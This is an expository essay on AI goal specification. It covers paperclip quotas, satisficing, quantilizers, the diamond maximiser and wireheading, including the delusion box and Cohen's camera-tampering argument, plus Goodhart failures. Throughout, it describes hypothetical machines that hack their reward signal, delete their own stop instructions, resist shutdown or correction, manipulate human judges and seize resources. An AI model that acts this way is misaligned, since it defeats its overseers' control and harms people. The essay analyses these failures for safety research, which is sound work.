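Bostrom discussed finite goals in 2012, in a passage that *A Little Puzzle about Termination* takes as its starting point. The machine's goal there is only 32 paperclips, while in *Superintelligence* it is exactly one million. Either machine may go on acquiring resources after it has met its quota, because it can never be certain that it has. It might have false memories, or it might have "merely hallucinated making the million paperclips", a line from *Superintelligence* quoted in *Paperclips broad and narrow scope goals*.

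Let the machine's utility be 1 if there are exactly one million paperclips and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is then simply the probability that it has succeeded. Suppose it is 99.9 per cent sure, and a recount would find and fix nine out of every ten possible mistakes. After the recount it would be 99.99 per cent sure. The gain is

0.9999 − 0.999 = 0.0009

and stopping gains nothing, so the machine recounts. If every further recount also removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk, the gains shrink quickly but never reach zero.

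| Recount | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 |
| Second | 0.9999 | 0.99999 | 0.00009 |
| Third | 0.99999 | 0.999999 | 0.000009 |

All the recounts the machine could make are together worth less than 0.001. That is still enough to justify turning a planet into counting equipment if the planet has no other value to the machine.

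The story needs a machine that can still repair its mistakes as well as one that doubts itself, because a recount helps only if the machine can correct what it finds. Counting alone doesn't change the number of paperclips, and a machine that reasons well can't expect it to raise its confidence on average. Most counts would make the machine slightly more confident, but an occasional bad result would make it much less confident, and the two effects balance out.

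People don't check endlessly like this. According to *Paperclips broad and narrow scope goals*, one reason is that we have many aims, and time spent checking on one is taken from the others. But several finite goals may be no safer than one, because a machine that has the goals of getting an Armani suit, a Prada bag and a Rolex can get all three and still be uncertain whether they are fakes.

Readers of *A Little Puzzle about Termination* raised two doubts about the endless checking. One compared the machine to a script that finds the prime factors of a number. Such a script checks its answer only if someone has written a checking step, and then only once. Unlike a script, Bostrom's machine chooses whatever action has the highest expected utility, so nobody has to program the recount. Another reader thought the main uncertainty would soon be whether the objects were what the user meant by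 paperclips, and that a sensible machine would ask. Someone replied that it would ask, and then take other steps to become more certain.

### Sure enough

The simplest repair is to let the machine stop when it is sure enough. If the designers set the threshold at 99 per cent, the machine in the table has already passed it and does not recount. The economist Herbert Simon called this approach satisficing, which means taking an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. A member of the reading group behind *Superintelligence 12* cited Simon and argued for dropping paperclip maximisers altogether, because people satisfice and intelligent machines would too. Another member answered that human minds are messy products of evolution, and that someone writing a mind from scratch could give it a single utility function.

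*A Little Puzzle about Termination* argues that the machine can stop without first checking whether it is really 99 per cent sure, or whether it is sure of that. Being 99 per cent sure is enough to trigger the instruction to stop, just as a thermostat switches off the heating at 20 degrees without checking its own thermometer.

Where the designers put the threshold matters more. They could leave the utility function alone and add a line to the program that shuts the machine down once its confidence is high enough. A machine that could not rewrite itself and did not know about the line would stop. But the line prevents recounts that would increase the machine's expected utility, so a machine able to edit its program would have a reason to delete it.

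Designers could instead write the threshold into the utility function, so that the machine's goal is to be 99 per cent sure it has made a million paperclips. It would then have no reason to delete the threshold. But it might be easier for the machine to make itself confident than to make the paperclips.

Another design chooses at random among all the plans that pass the threshold. Satisficing in this way removes the pressure towards extreme plans but doesn't rule them out, because a plan that starts with taking over the world may also give a 99 per cent chance of success. The machine could also pass the threshold by turning itself into a maximiser. One commenter added that if its chances of success ever fell below the threshold, it would have a reason to do so. The design's safety therefore depends on how common extreme plans are among those that pass.

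### Charging for effort and setting a deadline

A penalty on effort works differently, because it gives the machine a reason to stop. Suppose each recount subtracts 0.0001 of utility. The first recount adds 0.0009, so the machine does it. The second would add only 0.00009, which is less than the penalty, so the machine stops. It has no reason to remove the penalty, because the penalty is part of its utility function.

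Penalising effort is the most natural repair, and any business already applies a version of it, but effort is hard to define. If the penalty covers only the electricity the machine itself uses, the machine can reduce it by building a second machine to do the counting. One reader therefore wanted the penalty to cover any agents the machine creates to act on its behalf. The designers would then have to decide which agents those are, and whether they include a person the machine has persuaded to help.

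A penalty that stops the recounts may also be too small to prevent worse behaviour earlier. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody switches the machine off before it finishes. Preventing that would raise the machine's expected utility by about 0.1, a thousand times the penalty for a recount. The penalty would have to be large enough to discourage the machine from resisting people, yet small enough that it still made paperclips.

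Deadlines can also stop the checking. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and argues that gathering resources would only delay the milk. *Paperclips broad and narrow scope goals* objects that the machine might deliver the milk first and then convert the Earth into computers to confirm the delivery. An instruction to deliver the milk within the next ten minutes is safer, because after that time nothing the machine finds out can change whether it succeeded.

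A deadline works for milk, but for a project that takes twenty years, such as developing a new medicine, it leaves twenty years in which power and survival are useful.

*Paperclips broad and narrow scope goals* also defends a repeating quota of exactly ten million paperclips every year. Seizing the Earth to recount this year's paperclips might provoke human resistance or an unforeseen geological disaster, and either could ruin next year's production. After thousands of recounts, even an unlikely disaster of this kind would be a bigger risk than a counting error. But the argument depends on people being strong enough to resist. Unlike a single order for paperclips today, a repeating quota also gives the machine a reason to survive for as long as the quota runs.

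### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more general alternative to maximising called a quantilizer, a machine that ranks possible plans by their score and picks at random from the top few per cent instead of taking the best. The abstract of her paper, which appears in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), begins with the example of a machine that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

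The plans have to come from somewhere. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which says how likely each plan would be if the machine were not trying to score well. The base might be the plans that human traders would propose. Write q for the fraction of plans that the machine keeps. Cutting the list down to the best fraction q can multiply the probability of any particular plan by at most 1/q, so

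expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution

as long as harm is never negative. Suppose one human plan in a million would crash the market, and it happens to be the most profitable of all. A maximiser chooses it every time. A quantilizer that keeps the top 1 per cent chooses it at most once in 10,000 times.

Unlike the threshold, this puts a limit on the danger even if the designers don't know which plans are harmful. It would also deal with the recounts. After making a million paperclips, nearly everyone would count them once or twice and stop, so plans that convert the Earth into counting equipment would be extremely rare in the base distribution.

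*Explained simply quantilizers* describes the method as trading some capability for safety, with the fraction q setting the balance. If only one human plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantilizer that reliably found the cure would have to keep about one plan in a billion, and the limit on harm would then be a billion times the human level. Quantilizers are therefore best suited to tasks that people can already do fairly well.

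The guarantee weakens with repeated use. A risk of one in 10,000 is small for a single choice, but a machine that took that risk 10,000 times would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster. The calculation also depends on the base distribution being safe on average. If a few human plans have enormous consequences that nobody can trace, multiplying their expected harm by a hundred may be unacceptable.

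The quota example shows that a finite target does not by itself limit what a maximiser will do to reach it, but not that every machine with a finite target would behave this way. Adding a penalty, a deadline or a quantilizer would change the machine's behaviour, although each introduces new quantities that the designers must get right.

### A goal that chemistry can define

Even "paperclip" is hard to define for a machine that can build anything, although the examples so far have assumed that the designers could say what they wanted. They would have to decide whether a paperclip too small to hold paper counts, and whether one bent straight still does. Yudkowsky (2015) chose a target that is easier to define in Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, which sets the task of describing a program that would make as much diamond as physically possible.

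In the article, a carbon atom counts as diamond while it has covalent bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has. The machine's utility is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way, measured along each atom's own path as relativity requires. A one-carat diamond contains about 10^22 carbon atoms, so keeping it intact for a year adds about 10^22 atom-years, minus a little for surface atoms, which have fewer than four carbon neighbours. Even this definition needed some correction, after an early reader rightly asked whether a number in the article should be four.

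The designers also get an imaginary computer, finite but far larger than physics would allow, so slow hardware isn't an obstacle. They don't have to describe happiness or justice. If the definition is sound, whatever maximises it will look like diamond to us. Yudkowsky still considered the problem extremely hard and concluded that the complexity of human values cannot be the only thing that makes alignment difficult. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* gives a similar reason for studying designs that could reliably pursue any chosen goal at all.

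A diamond maximiser must still keep its goal of making diamonds while it rewrites itself and builds helpers. It must understand that its own computer is part of the world, or it might drop an anvil on that computer. It may also meet other agents that can predict its choices. Arbital sets these difficulties aside by describing a simpler version in which the computer is outside the world and nobody predicts its choices. The main difficulty left is to connect the word "diamond" in the goal to the right thing in the machine's model of the world, when nobody knows in advance what that model will look like. Yudkowsky calls this the ontology identification problem.

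If the machine's goal were defined in terms of its sensors, such as high readings on a diamond detector, it could reach that goal by feeding the detector a false signal. The definition is appealing as a way around the problem because a reading means the same thing whatever physics turns out to be true.

### When the physics changes

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, by de Blanc (2011), describes what happens when a machine replaces the model of the world its designers used to define its goal. His example is a machine that learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The machine then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in its basic description of the world. Until it translates the goal into the new model, it can't rank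 outcomes.

Chemists went through a mild version of this. They once distinguished elements largely by atomic weight, then discovered that atoms of one element can have different weights. If the designers of a diamond machine had defined carbon as the element with atoms of weight 12, the machine would have had to decide whether diamond made of heavier carbon atoms counted. Yudkowsky already knew about isotopes, so his definition covers that case, but he couldn't account for discoveries that nobody has made.

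De Blanc suggests a way to translate a goal and tests it on a very small world. A machine believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places.

The method looks for the translation between the two models that best preserves their structure. If the machine translates a place from the first model to the second, predicts the effect of a step in the second model and translates the result back, the answer should be close to what the first model predicts directly. The two models' predictions of what the machine will see should also agree. De Blanc measures the disagreement with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard statistical quantity, and a program searches for the translation that minimises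 the total.

Write φ(i|j) for the probability that place j in the new corridor corresponds to place i in the old one. The new utility is then

U_new(j) = Σ φ(i|j) × U_old(i)

where the sum runs over the four old places. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. It matched the middle place to the old second and third places with a probability of about one half each. The right end keeps a utility of 1 and everywhere else gets 0, which is what most people would expect.

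The result depends partly on the choice of goal, because the machine can detect when it is at an end of the corridor. If its goal had been to stand in the second place from the left, the same translation would give a utility of 1 to the new second place and about 0.5 to the middle. That may be a reasonable compromise, but nobody can tell from the structure of the corridor whether the designers would have wanted it. Diamonds may be more like the second place than the right end, since no simple observation identifies them in every possible physics.

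De Blanc presents the method as a starting point. It works only for models with a finite number of states, assumes that the machine's sensors and movements stay the same, and takes too much computation for large models. He suggests studying how people carry their values over when their understanding of the world changes. People clearly manage this to some extent, since jewellers could still recognise diamonds after physicists developed quantum mechanics, but that doesn't mean they can write down how they do it.

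### Training a machine to want diamonds

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner proposed giving a machine the goal through training, without a formula for diamond. The machine would first learn about the world from a large body of data and so acquire its own concept of a diamond. Its trainers would then reward it for reaching diamonds until that concept strongly influenced its decisions. Once it could think about its own future, it would protect its interest in diamonds, just as Gandhi refuses the pill. Turner also made the task easier by asking only for a machine that makes a great many diamonds, not as many as possible.

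Nate Soares of MIRI replied that a machine trained only to approach diamonds would never learn to think very well. Trainers would have to add harder tasks, and these would give it other aims. Even its training on diamonds might attract it to glittering things, to stones with a certain cut, or to being near diamonds, rather than make it want diamonds to exist. Soares expected the plan to fail when the machine became intelligent enough to reflect on this mixture of aims.

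The video-game agent that ran to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin gives Soares some support, because its training also rewarded the right thing but produced a different aim. Turner's plan has more room for error because its target is lower. A machine that cared about glitter and polished stones as well as diamonds might still fill a warehouse with diamonds, whereas Yudkowsky's problem requires a machine that would never trade a diamond for cut glass.

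## The reward maximiser: a machine that controls its own score

A reward maximiser's only goal is a high score, whereas diamonds, smiles and paperclips exist outside the machine that maximises them. People intended the score to measure how well the machine does some task, but it may be easier for a powerful machine to obtain reward by taking control of the reward signal than by doing the task. Researchers call this wireheading.

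### Rats with a lever

The word comes from brain-stimulation experiments. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, implanted electrodes in rats' brains and gave each rat a lever that switched on a brief current. Rats with an electrode in the septal area, deep in the forebrain, pressed the lever repeatedly. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) describes them as neglecting to eat so that they could keep activating the wire. The lever gave the rats a kind of reward that they would normally have to find food or a mate to get.

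In the machine version, a reinforcement learner finds a way to control the number it receives as reward. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for every minute its camera shows a clean floor. A simple robot can earn points only by cleaning. A cleverer one could tape a photograph of a clean floor over the lens, and an even cleverer one could send the "clean" signal straight to its processor. Unlike a pleasure maximiser, this robot maximises only its own signal, and it need not feel anything.

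### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of ideal agent would deceive themselves in this way. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, which changes nothing unless the agent programs it to. They then compared four agents that plan equally well but get their utility from different things.

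| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The reward it receives | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal seeker | Observations that show it has reached its goal, the sooner the better | Shows itself those observations |
| Prediction seeker | Correctly predicting its next observation | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge seeker | Ruling out possible explanations of what it observes | Does not use it consistently |

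The reinforcement learner's choice takes only a little algebra. Let p be the probability, in the agent's estimation, that it has a working delusion box, and let r be the average reward it could earn honestly, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box brings an expected reward of at least p. Without the box, the agent earns r if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, so its expected reward is at most pr + (1 − p). Using the box is therefore certain to be better once

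p > 1 / (2 − r)

If an agent could earn 0.5 honestly, it switches by the time it is two-thirds sure of the box. If it could earn 0.9, it switches by the time it is about 91 per cent sure. Being good at the task delays the switch but doesn't prevent it, because the agent can bring p as close to 1 as it likes by exploring.

The goal seeker may need much less evidence. The value of reaching its goal halves with every step. Suppose it could use the box to fake success in three steps but would need ten to succeed honestly. The box is then worth at least p/8 and the honest route 1/1,024, so it uses the box once p exceeds 1/128 (less than one per cent).

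The knowledge seeker has no use for the box, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that this design may suit a general AI best. It behaves as they intended, but few people want a machine whose only aim is to learn. It has no more reason to care about people than a paperclip maximiser has, and it might learn a great deal from experiments that would kill them. Hibbard objects that engineers need a remedy they can apply to machines with many different jobs.

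Ring and Orseau call their results "arguments" because most of them are not complete proofs. Their agents are also idealised versions of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which no real computer could run. According to the reference entry *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

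### Why the machine would not sit idle

A machine that has set its own reward to the maximum is not necessarily harmless. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest in a note that such a machine might never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware. Their argument is reasonable for an agent that treats itself as outside the world, but it does not apply to a machine that knows it runs on a computer that people can unplug.

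Ring and Orseau examine this case in the second half of their paper, where they place the agent's code in the world and let the world change it. In their simplest example, the reinforcement learner either keeps its own code or becomes a "simpleton" that always sets its reward to zero. With its code intact, the agent can use the delusion box to receive a reward of 1 at every step. Its total reward is therefore the number of steps for which its code survives, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve itself.

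This agent would also be more alert than an addict. It needs to falsify only its reward, so it can still see everything else, including anyone coming to switch it off. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to replace their whole view of the world with a false one, and they may need to make themselves safe first. Ring and Orseau suggest that an agent might do this by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

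The two agents match only in this stripped-down example, and only if the agent already knows how its environment works. More generally, a wireheading machine can't receive reward when it is off, just as Omohundro's robot can't play chess when it is off.

### The number on the box

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne set out the assumptions behind this danger in the 2022 paper *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Cohen explains them in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is compared with how good it could be. A camera films the box, a program reads the number, and an AI receives it as reward.

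The magic box removes the difficulty of measuring what people want, because its number is always right. But the AI's experience fits two explanations of its reward. The reward might be the number on the box, as the designers intended, or the number the camera records. The two numbers are the same throughout training, so the AI cannot tell from past data which explanation is correct. It can find out by putting a piece of paper showing a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, and the AI learns that it should control what the camera records.

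To reach this point, Cohen has to assume that the AI thinks about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. He thinks an AI needs this ability to do difficult work in the world, because it must keep working out what new tasks require. He also has to assume that the AI plans sensibly under uncertainty, so that it runs a test when it expects to gain more from the answer than it loses by testing. Cohen has designed an agent that does not plan this way, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that do.

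The AI must also start without an overwhelming bias towards the intended explanation. Cohen thinks a chess program would have such a bias, because "I get reward for winning at chess" is far simpler than a theory involving the Earth, a computer and a score that someone could alter. The program could hardly test the longer theory through chess moves. But a machine whose work already requires it to understand cameras and computers needs very little extra detail to represent the unintended explanation. Cohen also assumes that a highly intelligent machine could usually find a test that sacrifices little reward.

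Finally, the machine must be able to secure the signal permanently and defeat anyone who tries to stop it. These two conditions seem the least certain, because they depend on what the machine can physically do and how well people have prepared. If they don't hold, the machine may still interfere with its reward, but people can switch it off. If every condition holds, the outcome is very bad. Members of the team wrote in an essay for The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

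A machine that already controls the camera has reason to keep making itself more secure. Cohen gives the example of a comet that might hit the computer. Suppose the machine expects a million years of maximum reward, with one chance in a million of losing all of it. Reducing the risk to one in ten million gains it an average of 0.9 more years of reward. People would not bother with so small an improvement because they have other uses for the effort, but the machine has none, so it takes whatever resources reduce the risk, including those people need to live.

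One of the podcast's hosts asked why a machine that could build a defence against comets would not simply change a value in its own memory. Cohen answered that it would still expect someone to shut it down the next day. It might also avoid tinkering with its own computer once its reward was almost certain, in case something went wrong. The host was not persuaded that the machine would find hacking itself harder, and suggested it might do both. That seems right, but it doesn't make the machine any safer, because it would also have to protect the altered memory.

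The other host suggested training the machine not to trust the camera. Its designers could hold up false numbers and press a button to signal that those rewards didn't count. Cohen replied that the data would still fit an unintended explanation, in which the reward is the number the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. This explanation is only slightly longer than the old one. He thought designers might make the unintended explanation so complicated that the machine never considered it, and he wanted researchers to find out whether that could work.

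### Learning what to value

Another response is to stop using reward as the goal. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argues that reinforcement learning can only define agents that aim to maximise expected reward, and that this is not a human goal. He proposes a "value learner", which starts out unsure of its utility function and treats what it observes as evidence about it. The machine scores an outcome x as

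Σ P(U | evidence) × U(x)

where the sum runs over all the utility functions U that it thinks might be right. Suppose it considers it 80 per cent likely that people want a meadow left alone and 20 per cent likely that they want it mown. If satisfying the right wish is worth 1, leaving the meadow alone scores 0.8 and mowing it scores 0.2. New evidence would change these figures, but nobody sends the machine a reward that it could intercept.

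When Dewey's paper appeared, some readers objected that a machine with a utility function still computes a number and tries to make it large, so it must be a reward maximiser too. Dewey answered that a reward maximiser may manipulate whoever hands out its rewards, whereas a machine with a utility function ranks futures by the function it has now, so tampering with the number does not make a future rank higher.

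Dewey is right about this difference, but his design relies on the programmers to specify what counts as evidence about the machine's utility function. If they choose badly, the machine will learn the wrong values and pursue them.

### Hibbard's model-based utility

Hibbard took up the problem of the delusion box a few years after his argument with Yudkowsky about smiley faces. He explains his solution using the example of his dogs, which are out of sight. Because he can't hear them, he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges that they are reasonably happy. He cares about the state of the dogs in his mental model of the world, not the sights and sounds that reach him, so a film about happy dogs would not satisfy him. Hibbard proposes that a machine should likewise first learn a model of its environment and then compute its utility from that model.

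In the simpler of his two examples, the environment contains an on/off switch. The switch takes a random position every fourth step and otherwise stays where it is. The machine scores 1 when it correctly predicts the switch's next position and 0 when it is wrong. It can normally see the switch, but it also has a delusion box that can replace what it sees with a signal the machine chooses.

A machine that watches the switch can be certain of three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other. Its average score is

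(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875

If the agent leaves the delusion box on, it has to guess the real switch's position every time and its average score falls to 0.5, so it has a reason to keep looking at the real switch. If its score had depended on the position it saw, it could have bet "on", used the box to show itself "on" and scored 1 every time.

The machine protects its view of the world because accurate information helps it score. Hibbard notes that this incentive disappears once the machine has learned how a perfectly predictable environment works, because further observation would add nothing. He also admits that two examples do not prove the method works for a broad class of agents.

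His paper does prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent will not rewrite its utility function to make self-deception attractive, because the agent judges the rewrite by its present function, as Gandhi judges the pill by his present values. The proof assumes that the agent changes itself only for a definite improvement and that nothing in the environment can read or alter its program. Real machines will often fail to meet the second assumption.

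Like the diamond machine, a model-based machine has to connect its goal to the right thing in a model it has not yet learned. Hibbard imagines a utility function that gives 1 when a man named John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The machine has to find John Smith in its model and then work out whether he is healthy. Hibbard mostly assumes that good enough methods for doing this will exist. A mistake in the model itself can be just as serious. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short note for general readers, Hibbard points out that someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

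### Corrupting the reward generator

A machine that doesn't deceive itself may still change the people it serves. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) argues that no set of rules can adequately describe human values, so a machine should learn them statistically. People's judgements then replace the reward signal. The machine could improve its score by making people easier to please, and an accurate model of the world would help it do so. Hibbard calls this corrupting the reward generator and identifies it with Bostrom's perverse instantiation.

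His remedy is a utility function with three arguments: the outcome at some moment, the moment at which people hold the values used to judge it, and the model of the world from which the machine works out the outcome and the values. The designers can therefore have the machine judge a future outcome by the values people hold today.

Suppose people today would rate an ordinary future 7 out of 10. They would give 1 to a future in which the machine has altered everyone to enjoy staring at a wall, but the altered people would give it 10. A machine that judged each future by the values people would hold in it would alter everyone, because 10 is more than 7. A machine that used today's values would compare 1 with 7 and leave people as they are.

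This removes the incentive to manufacture approval, which worried Hibbard's critics in 2006. Approval that the machine produces later does not count, because the judges are people it has not yet had the chance to change. But the machine could still learn today's values wrongly, and people today may have no settled opinion about a future they can barely imagine.

Choosing the date is harder. If the designers fix it permanently, the machine will defend the values of that date against every later change, good or bad. A machine that had learned its values in 1700 might have tried to prevent the abolition of slavery. Hibbard recognises the problem and discusses systems that adapt as humanity's values evolve. But if the date moves forward, the machine may again gain by influencing the values people will hold when it next learns from them.

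*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when agents that learn their values face a problem of this kind, and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it because it gains nothing from steering the learning process towards one set of values over another. An indifferent agent won't corrupt its own learning, but for the same reason it may not stop someone else from doing so. Neither Hibbard's function nor Armstrong's agent gives the designers a way to decide which changes in human values are legitimate.

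### Would a trained machine want reward?

All of these arguments are about machines that choose actions by how much reward or utility they expect. Alex Turner, who proposed training a machine to pursue diamonds, questioned whether reinforcement learning produces machines that pursue reward at all. His 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* argues that reward shapes a system during training, as a chisel shapes a statue, but need not become the system's goal.

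The argument is easiest to follow in a simple version of the methods Turner had in mind, called policy gradients. After the system takes an action a in a situation s, the training program changes the network's adjustable numbers θ by

Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gave the action, and the gradient ∇ is the direction in which changing θ raises that probability fastest. The reward R and a constant α set the size of the change. A positive reward therefore makes the system more likely to do the same thing in similar situations. The network need not receive R as an input or have any concept of reward.

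Each reward the cleaning robot receives strengthens whatever processes led it to clean, which might include noticing dirt and moving towards it. If it has never taped a photograph over its camera, no reward has strengthened that behaviour. It may later learn that the photograph would bring more reward and still not want to use it. Many people avoid a drug they know would give them intense pleasure, partly because they don't want to become people who care only about the drug. Olds and Milner's rats, by contrast, kept pressing the lever after the current had rewarded them for pressing it. The video-game agent that ran past the coin also fits Turner's argument.

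Turner's argument is weaker for a system that models its future reward and searches for actions that increase it. AIXI does this by definition, so Ring and Orseau's results still hold for the agents they describe. Some practical systems also learn to predict reward and use the predictions to plan. Whether such a system would tamper with its reward depends on what it predicts and how it uses the prediction.

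Another reply draws on Cohen's case for machines that think about their reward. He told Hear This Idea that trial and error might produce a system that does a narrow task well without thinking about its reward. But a system that could succeed at many unfamiliar tasks would have to work out what each one required as it went along. If training rewards success across thousands of different tasks, it may favour systems that work out what will earn reward in each case. Trained models sometimes cheat on their tasks. If a system stumbles on a way to tamper with its reward during training, the same formula will make it more likely to tamper again.

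Cohen's reply shows why a capable system might understand its reward in detail, but it doesn't settle whether the system would value reward for its own sake. A job applicant studies what the interviewer wants to hear because she wants the job, and she loses interest in the interviewer's opinion once she is hired. Similarly, a machine such as Ngo's squiggle maximiser might pursue reward throughout training as a means to some other goal, and its scores would look the same as a reward maximiser's.

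## What the examples share and where they differ

People would probably fare equally badly under a squiggle maximiser and a reward maximiser once either machine had the power to act on its goal. Four conditions together produce this result in most of the examples: the machine's score omits something people value; the machine maximises that score; its options grow because it becomes more intelligent or gains better technology; and the omitted things need resources that the machine could use to raise its score.

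The disaster may not happen if any one of these conditions is missing. A machine whose score omitted nothing would do good by maximising it, and a machine that accepted a good-enough plan might leave people alone. As long as the smile machine has few options, it gets its smiles by pleasing people. If paperclips could be made only from an unwanted mineral on a distant planet, the paperclip machine would have no reason to touch the Earth, except to stop people from interfering. The condition about resources applies even when the product is a proof or a high reward, because the computers and defences behind it still need matter and energy.

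A score can also go wrong by including something it shouldn't. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows in a small mathematical model that even a slight reward for a means can make a machine abandon the end. Imagine a machine that earns 100 points for each hospital it completes. Its designers add 5 points for every day it holds money, because hospitals cost money. If a hospital takes 100 days to build and uses up the money at the start, building earns about one point a day and hoarding earns five, so the machine never builds anything.

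### Dividing a hundred units

A small example shows how raising a score can help people at first and harm them later. A machine has 100 units of some resource, such as land or energy, to divide between smiles and everything else people value. If it spends s units on smiles and e units on the rest, its score is V = s. The last two columns of the table give two possible formulas for how much the division is worth to people.

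| Smiles (s) | Everything else (e) | Machine's score | True value if √s + √e | True value if √(s × e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 12.6 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 50 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 0 |

The score rises at every step, but true value rises only until the even division, then falls below its starting level. Someone who saw only the first step would have good evidence that smiles were a reliable measure.

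How much people lose depends on how well one good can replace another. Under the first formula, extra smiles partly make up for the lack of everything else, as music can partly make up for having no novels. Under the second, they don't make up for it at all, just as extra food doesn't help someone who has no water. If the goods replaced each other perfectly, true value would be s + e, every division would be worth 100, and turning everything into smiles would do no harm.

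The difference matters even more if the machine acquires new resources. Suppose it collects 10,000 units and spends them all on smiles. Under the first formula, the result is worth 100, about seven times the best that people could have had with their original 100 units. People still lose out, because dividing the 10,000 units evenly would be worth 141. Under the second formula, the result is worth nothing, however much the machine collects. People who disagree about hedonium disagree partly about which formula is closer to the truth when s stands for pleasure.

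### What happens to the things a score omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In its model, people care about L attributes of the world, and more of each is always better. Limited resources prevent all of them from rising together. Each attribute has a minimum value. A robot's score depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L.

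Their first theorem is that if the robot's changes to the world settle at a final state, every attribute omitted from its score ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could improve its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that the score includes, so the state would not be final.

The paper illustrates the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. If the system maximises a score that covers only revenue and engagement, the total could at first rise to 20,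 when all four reach 5. If nothing can fall below zero, the system ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.1.

A final state with some attributes at their floors need not be terrible. The second theorem gives two conditions under which true value must fall below any chosen level. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor. The case of perfect replacement fails the first condition, because the machine can trade everything else for smiles forever without making the world worse. The allocation of 100 units fails the second, because spending on everything else cannot go below zero, so under the first formula true value never falls below 10. Omitting pain is more worrying, because pain can make a life far worse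 than one that merely lacks pleasure.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. One is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. But designers who could list all these attributes could have put them in the score. The other remedy is to keep changing the score. At the division of 10 and 90, an extra unit of smiles raises the first formula by about 0.16, and taking a unit from everything else lowers it by only about 0.05, so smiles are the right target for the moment. At 50 and 50 the two figures are equal, and people should stop the robot or give it a new score.

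This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't waste the resources it uses. Without the second assumption, the robot might destroy a great deal to raise its score slightly, and the only safe policy is to switch it off at once. The robot must also let people change how it is scored. An ordinary maximiser would resist that change, as Gandhi refuses the pill, because its later actions would probably do worse by its current goal.

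### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure that the law covers. A remedy for one kind may do nothing about another.

Regressional failure is the mildest kind. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), will choose some tall people who play badly. In the simplest model, a candidate's score is their true value plus noise. If both vary equally around zero, a candidate who scores 4 has an expected true value of only 2. Any imperfect measure has this problem, but a candidate who scores 4 still has a higher expected true value than one who scores 3.

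Extremal failure happens when selection reaches cases unlike those in which people observed the relationship between the measure and the goal. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so a formula based on its ordinary readings will fail to predict the damage from a hurricane. The same thing happens when a recogniser trained on human faces gives a high score to a molecular drawing. This type is harder to anticipate than the first, because the measure may work perfectly until conditions change.

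Causal failure occurs when someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its connection to the goal. For example, a teacher can raise marks by altering the register, without teaching anybody anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a chatbot whose longer answers may tend to be better because having more information to give increases both length and quality. Padding an answer makes it longer without adding information.

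Adversarial failure involves another agent with goals of its own. According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The cleaning robot that tapes a photograph over its camera does much the same. Its designers rewarded it for scoring well on a measure, and it found another way to get the score.

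The smile machine can fail in more than one of these ways. Yudkowsky's version with a perfect recogniser shows a causal failure, because wiring people's faces into smiles breaks the link between smiling and being happy.

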